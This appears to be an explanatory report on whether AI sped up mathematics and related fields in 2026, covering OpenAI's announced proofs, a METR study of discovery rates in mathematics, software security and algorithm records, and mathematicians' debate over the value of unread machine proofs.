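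OpenAI made three more announcements on 26 October, including a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A Kakeya set contains a line segment of length 1 pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero area or volume, but the conjecture is that its dimension must still equal that of the space around it. Mathematicians had already proved this in up to three dimensions.

Another was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT. With n true-or-false variables, there are 2^n combinations to try. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but under the hypothesis the number of steps must still grow at least as fast as 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. A disproof would mean algorithms can get c as close to zero as anyone likes, although they might still be too slow to use. OpenAI published the model's output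 for both results so that experts could start working through it.

OpenAI has not released the third proof, which concerns whether Yang–Mills theory, the basis of much of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. The related Millennium Problem also asks for a proof of a "mass gap", a minimum energy above that of empty space. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's proof is 1,147 pages long and is with a committee of five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it. Other mathematicians cannot check it until then.

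## Whether mathematics as a field has sped up, compared with other fields

Solving a single problem, even a famous one, shows that AI has become more capable, but not that the field is producing more results. Measuring the field's output requires counting results over several years to see whether the rate has changed. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, which produced the time-horizon estimates, tried this in August 2026 for mathematics, software security and algorithms.

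### Looking for a change of slope

In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), Cunningham and Rush plot all the public data they could find on the dates of discoveries. They count any advance in public knowledge as a discovery, including a faster version of an existing algorithm. They look for lines that climb more steeply after January 2026, which they chose as the point when AI's effects might begin to show.

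This method treats a proof that a mathematician found with a chatbot's help the same as one that an AI found alone, so nobody has to divide the credit. But other changes around the same time, such as a new reporting rule or a surge of interest in a subject, can also change the trend. The choice of January is also somewhat arbitrary, and one of the mathematics series had already turned upward in 2024.

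METR published the study among its *Notes*, which it describes as rough updates and speculation. AI agents collected and analysed the data. Cunningham and Rush audited the results but expect mistakes remain. They had about seven months of data after the breakpoint and could not see discoveries that AI companies kept private.

### Twice as many papers

The clearest rise in mathematics is in papers submitted to arXiv, where researchers post work before peer review. Monthly submissions in combinatorics averaged 368 in 2025, then rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July.

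Cunningham and Rush warn against treating the number of papers as a count of discoveries. If the share of papers with a worthwhile new result had halved over the same months, the doubling in papers would not have increased the field's output. Journal acceptances would be a better measure, but referees can take many months, so most of the July papers are still awaiting a decision.

The growth extends well beyond mathematics. The Insider reports that monthly submissions to arXiv doubled over eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The artificial intelligence section grew more than sixfold in those two years.

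Such counts are easy to get wrong. In February the Columbia mathematician Peter Woit reported that submissions in theoretical particle physics had nearly doubled. After a reader pointed out that he might have counted papers by the date of their latest revision, he posted corrected figures in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026). These showed that December submissions had risen 5%, from 815 to 855, rather than from 780 to 1,192. But *HEP-TH and AI* (Woit, 2026) later reported a larger increase, with monthly submissions by August 49% higher than a year earlier.

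Changes to arXiv's rules also affect the numbers. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that from 21 January first-time authors needed an endorsement from an established author in their field. This rule took effect almost exactly at the study's breakpoint, but it should have reduced submissions, so it can't explain the rise. The series has been much less useful since 1 October, when arXiv began limiting everyone to two submissions a month, including rejected papers. A flat line after September could reflect this cap rather than a change in how much mathematics people are doing.

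### Lists of open problems

Problems that mathematicians listed years ago are a better test, because nobody can raise the number solved by splitting one result into several papers. This table shows their status in August 2026.

| List | Problems | Solved in all | Solved with AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Green's open problems | 101 | 16 | 1, and half of another |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5 | 1 |
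| Open Problems Project (geometry) | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Hilbert's problems (1900) | 28 parts | 12 | 0 |
| Millennium Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The result on Smale's list was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude. The other two were solutions to Problem 44 and half of Problem 100 on Green's list, which covers number theory and related fields. The third solution from that list in 2026 has no AI label. Green had not yet marked any of the three problems from his list as solved.

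Green's list had 13 dated solutions between 2019 and 2025, a steady 1.9 a year. At that rate, about 1.2 would have arrived between January and mid-August 2026. If solutions arrive independently, the probability of three or more in that period would be about 11% at the earlier rate. That is suggestive, but far too weak to establish an acceleration. Solutions to the Open Problems Project, by contrast, have slowed, with 13 of the 17 dating from 2010 or earlier.

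There are enough Erdős problems to show a real trend, but the recorded solution dates are unreliable. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, warns that he may mark a problem as solved decades after its solution. Cunningham and Rush instead used the publication year of the paper cited for each solution. They found an increase in solutions in 2024, which they can't explain, and another in 2026, when many solutions have an AI label. They conclude that discovery in mathematics has probably accelerated somewhat.

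### What the autumn's results would change

Only one Millennium Problem was solved in 26 years, but the total may now be three. If mathematicians accept both OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, two will have been solved within three months. At a rate of one every 25 years, the chance of two or more in a single year is under 0.1%, and at four times that rate it is still only about 1%. Both problems are also on Smale's list, and the Riemann hypothesis is part of Hilbert's eighth problem. If both proofs are accepted, it would be hard to argue that the most famous problems are still being solved at their old rate.

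Famous problems are a biased sample, though, because companies choose them for the attention a solution attracts. OpenAI spent millions of dollars' worth of computing on one. The 722 manuscripts it released in October are more relevant to ordinary mathematics, and there are almost as many of them as combinatorics papers that arXiv received in July. OpenAI posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to L'Express' *IA : les mathématiciens déjà débordés*, so arXiv's counts don't include them.

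The release date of OpenAI's results is also weak evidence of the rate of discovery, because the company released on one day what its model had produced over a longer period. Hindustan Times reports that rumours of the release led mathematicians to rush out their own AI-assisted work before OpenAI could publish. Some papers from early October would otherwise have appeared later, perhaps in a more polished form.

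These results would give Cunningham and Rush good reason to report a clear acceleration in the number of proofs, but no measure of how valuable the proofs are. The most extreme forecast in their study has not come true. In August the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki expected "at least a million proven conjectures" by the end of the year, about 25 times the number of papers arXiv received in September across all subjects.

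### Security flaws

Software security is an example of sharp acceleration. The next table uses the study's counts of publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker might exploit. The fourth column shows the 2026 figure, extrapolated to a full year, divided by the 2025 total.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly pace compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
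| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | At least 46% |
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 42% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

The shares in the last column are uncertain. Most of cURL's AI-marked reports name only the finder's employer, which is an AI security company. Some people who used AI may not have mentioned it. Microsoft attributes its rising numbers partly to AI, though few of its reports carry an AI label.

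The number of software flaws found can grow faster than the danger averted. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers were known to have used. The gap may narrow, since attacks can come months or years after disclosure. In general, the more severe categories grew more slowly. It is similarly unclear how many of the additional submissions to arXiv matter.

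### Algorithm records

Cunningham and Rush examined seven long-running records in algorithmic optimization, which means making a program faster or better at a fixed task. They found no clear acceleration in any of them.

| Record | Recent progress | AI's part |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | One small speed improvement |
| Gurobi, a solver for planning problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in 2022–2025 | None credited |
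| MIPLIB, solutions to hard planning problems | Busiest in 2019–2020 | None stated |
| Hutter Prize, compressing Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 | None claimed |
| nanoGPT, training a small language model | Regular gains since September 2025 | Five contributions |
| CIFAR-10, training an image classifier | Record of 2.59 seconds cut by about 23% | Set the newest recognised record |
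| Matrix-multiplication exponent | From 2.3737 to 2.3713 since 2010 | None |

The exponent in the last row describes how the work of multiplying two large matrices grows with their size. AlphaEvolve's method for 4 × 4 matrices, which uses 48 multiplications, gives an exponent of about 2.79 when applied repeatedly to larger ones. The method was a new result for that one small size and did not improve the record exponent.

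The flat lines puzzled Cunningham and Rush because in January 2026 a research group had reported new records on all five optimization problems it tried, at trivial cost. If that result were typical, the public records should have started improving quickly.

### What laboratories and cheap checking explain

The two reasons to expect mathematics to speed up early are that its results are easy to check and that it needs no laboratory. The table compares these factors with the change in output.

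| Field | Does it need a laboratory? | Is a result cheap to check? | Has output accelerated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | No | Usually, by running the attack | Yes, sharply |
| Mathematics | No | Yes in Lean, otherwise slow | Papers yes, results probably |
| Algorithmic optimization | No | Yes, by timing or scoring the program | Not visibly |
| Theoretical particle physics | No | No | Papers yes, results unknown |
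| Laboratory sciences | Yes | Rarely | No comparable data |

Optimization has both of these advantages more clearly than mathematics does, yet it shows the least change, so the two advantages may not be enough. Cunningham and Rush offer four possible explanations for the differences between fields: spending, difficulty, secrecy and poor data.

Spending probably accounts for part of the rise in vulnerabilities found. In April Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing flaws with its model Mythos Preview. No figures exist for spending by field, so nobody can say how much of the difference between fields it explains. It does not seem to explain everything, because the researcher Jerry Tworek says people have already used a lot of computing on the nanoGPT record with "not much coming out of it yet".

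Companies might plausibly keep secret anything that makes AI cheaper to train or run. Google DeepMind said that AlphaEvolve had sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23%, which saved 1% of the total training time. OpenAI credited GPT-5.6 Sol with making text generation more than 15% more efficient. Companies have strong reason to keep similar gains secret, and Anthropic restricts how much its public Fable 5 model will help with building frontier language models. But they have little commercial reason to hide a better chess program or a smaller copy of Wikipedia.

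Poor data obscures the mathematics results more than the optimization results. Stockfish's testers play each new version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine, which measures progress far more precisely than guesses about when Erdős problems were solved. If AI had doubled Stockfish's rate of improvement, these tests would probably show it.

The remaining factor is difficulty, and the type of target may matter more than the subject. An optimization record is a single target that many people have already tried to beat, often with automatic tests that helped them long before language models arrived. Old software and lists of open problems contain many separate targets, some of which had received little attention. A system that is no better than an expert, but much cheaper, can work through thousands of these neglected targets without beating any record that experts have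 worked on for years.

Differences in how people measure progress add to the contrast. A hundred new vulnerabilities raise the count by a hundred even if most are minor, while a hundred tiny improvements to a program may together make it only 5% faster. Mathematics might look more like optimization if anyone could measure its total value instead of counting proofs.

The laboratory row is empty because Cunningham and Rush have no series for experimental science. They note that peers usually judge physicists, chemists and biologists on the quality of their work, which can't be measured with a single number. Cunningham and Rush's only data on physical technologies are prices that end in 2013, long before current AI. Amodei's timetable for faster drug development is a forecast. The compression argument's central prediction, that fields with slow experiments will fall behind mathematics, is therefore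 still untested. A proper test would need dated records of when laboratory projects began, how long each experiment ran and when the result appeared, which nobody has yet collected.

### Faster projects and slower readers

Individual mathematicians describe large time savings. Geordie Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he could run an experiment in 20 minutes that two years earlier would have taken two weeks, though most of his experiments fail. Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimization method. He needed about 12 hours over three days for a simplified version and a few more days for the full result, and he checked every step himself.

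Across the whole field, that role falls to referees and editors, whose time is part of the h in the bottleneck formula. In a *Nature* feature, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), Lauren Williams of Harvard says that AI can write convincing arguments whose mistakes take a long time to find. Castelvecchi put the limit for AI proofs in May 2026 at three or four pages. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told him that models the company was testing internally could already exceed that and might soon reach ten pages, but could not yet reach a hundred. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper, which came out less than four months later, was 166 pages long.

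The volunteers who screen papers for arXiv have also fallen behind, even though screening is much lighter work than refereeing. IT之家's *AI 灌水稿激增* (2026) reports that good papers were waiting days or weeks longer because a few authors submitted many poor ones. According to RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, Kevin Buzzard says he can no longer look through each day's new papers without AI tools to pick out the most valuable.

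If an expert needed one 40-hour week to check and understand each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, the whole set would take about 14 years of full-time work. Formal proofs would shorten the checking but not the understanding. L'Express reports Woit's complaint that many experts would have to spend months on the papers even if every proof were correct.

Dahlgren reports in *Blackboards, chessboards and AIs* that by April, Terence Tao thought the bottleneck in research had shifted from finding proofs to digesting them. Tao predicted that mathematicians would stop counting an undigested proof as a solution. If they do, the field's output will have risen much less than the number of proofs.

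### The Fields medallists' letter

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields Medallists published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. More than 7,200 people had signed it by 16 September. Howlett, in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, notes that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video months earlier. Tao now describes the companies as racing to build powerful autonomous AI whether or not it has value for society.

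The medallists argue that solving problems is a means to conceptual understanding, and that companies treat it as an end. According to Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they fear that the mass production of "true/false" statements could "destroy fertile ground". Companies rush to announce solutions without a proper account of the new methods or the earlier work they depend on. Ideas from AI would then never fully become part of mathematics, because people need to develop them and pass them on. In Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares this to being dropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

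*Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives a good example of what someone can learn from a failed attempt at a proof. When Timothy Gowers was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences. Starting from 0, 1, 8, 27 and 64, this gives 1, 7, 19 and 37, then 6, 12 and 18, then 6 and 6. He found that repeatedly taking differences of n-th powers always leads to a constant row equal to n!, which is 6 for cubes. This didn't help him prove the theorem, but he understood the topic far better when he later met it at school.

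Gowers agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but objects that mathematicians range from those who seek understanding in order to solve problems to those who solve problems in order to understand. He places himself at the problem-solving end and does not want to tell others there that their approach is wrong. He has had free access to OpenAI's models but says the company has never paid him.

Akshay Venkatesh, at the other end of that range, is concerned about losing direct experience of mathematics. He told Quanta Magazine that any piece of mathematics can be formulated in infinitely many ways, and that human values govern the choice. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) goes further, describing human understanding as the product of mathematical work and theorems and proofs as its residue. On that view, even an accurate count of solved problems would not measure what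 mathematical work produces.

### Proofs that nobody has read

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, takes nearly the opposite view. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully understood. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof thousands of pages long, more than any one person can absorb. He sees building on machine-checked proofs as an extension of the same practice.

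The Riemann hypothesis is a strong example for Nguyen's argument. Mathematicians have proved many theorems by assuming it is true, including the tight bound on the error in estimating the number of primes. If the checked proof is right, it made all of these theorems unconditional, whether or not anyone understood it. By this measure, the field gained many results in a day.

Nguyen's argument is weaker for a problem whose answer has few uses. Much of the value of such a problem lies in methods that people can apply elsewhere, and people cannot learn them from a proof that nobody has read. He accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but also calls understanding, in some sense, a luxury.

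Some AI proofs do help mathematicians understand the mathematics. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and his colleagues asked a Google DeepMind system to prove a simple case of a conjecture in geometry. Its proof was clear enough to reveal a structure they had not noticed, which gave them the idea for the general case. ChatGPT's solution to Erdős Problem 1196 linked whole numbers to probability in a way that surprised specialists. Fast proofs and understanding therefore conflict less than the letter suggests, provided that people have time to read the proofs.

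M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich who wrote the other response, agrees with the medallists about understanding but also blames mathematicians. Universities have long judged researchers by their publications, so he finds it strange to reward output for decades and then complain when machines produce it efficiently. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to press for different rewards. His argument also applies to the surge of papers on arXiv, since a limit of two a month addresses the number of papers but not the incentive to produce them.

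### Choosing questions and training people

Choosing problems is still largely a human task. Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that this is a judgement call that people will keep making for a while. AI can influence the choice, however. Williamson and four colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to find large values of a quantity related to ways of shuffling a deck. When they studied the program it wrote, they noticed that it was building high-dimensional cubes inside a structure mathematicians had studied for 50 years, and they recognised that this answered a question nobody had asked.

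The influence could also be harmful. A group of mathematicians worried about how AI was changing their work wrote the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed in June. They fear that researchers will crowd into problems that suit the new tools and neglect others, according to The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities*. The lists of solved problems would then look impressive even though whole areas had made no progress.

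Competition for credit also affects the pace of research. Researchers have reason to stop sharing early ideas if they expect a company to hear about their half-solved problem and finish it within days. A committee of mathematicians that advises OpenAI asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI refused because it wants to keep measuring its internal models.

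In the long run, the field's pace may depend most on the supply of mathematicians. Joel David Hamkins of Notre Dame has stopped assigning much of his homework because so many students hand in AI-written answers. Another mathematician told Quanta Magazine that AI might speed up today's researchers while preventing the training of new ones. Dahlgren is more hopeful and expects the shortage of people who can digest proofs to create jobs for experts. Universities can train people for those jobs only if students still learn to work through hard problems that a chatbot could solve.
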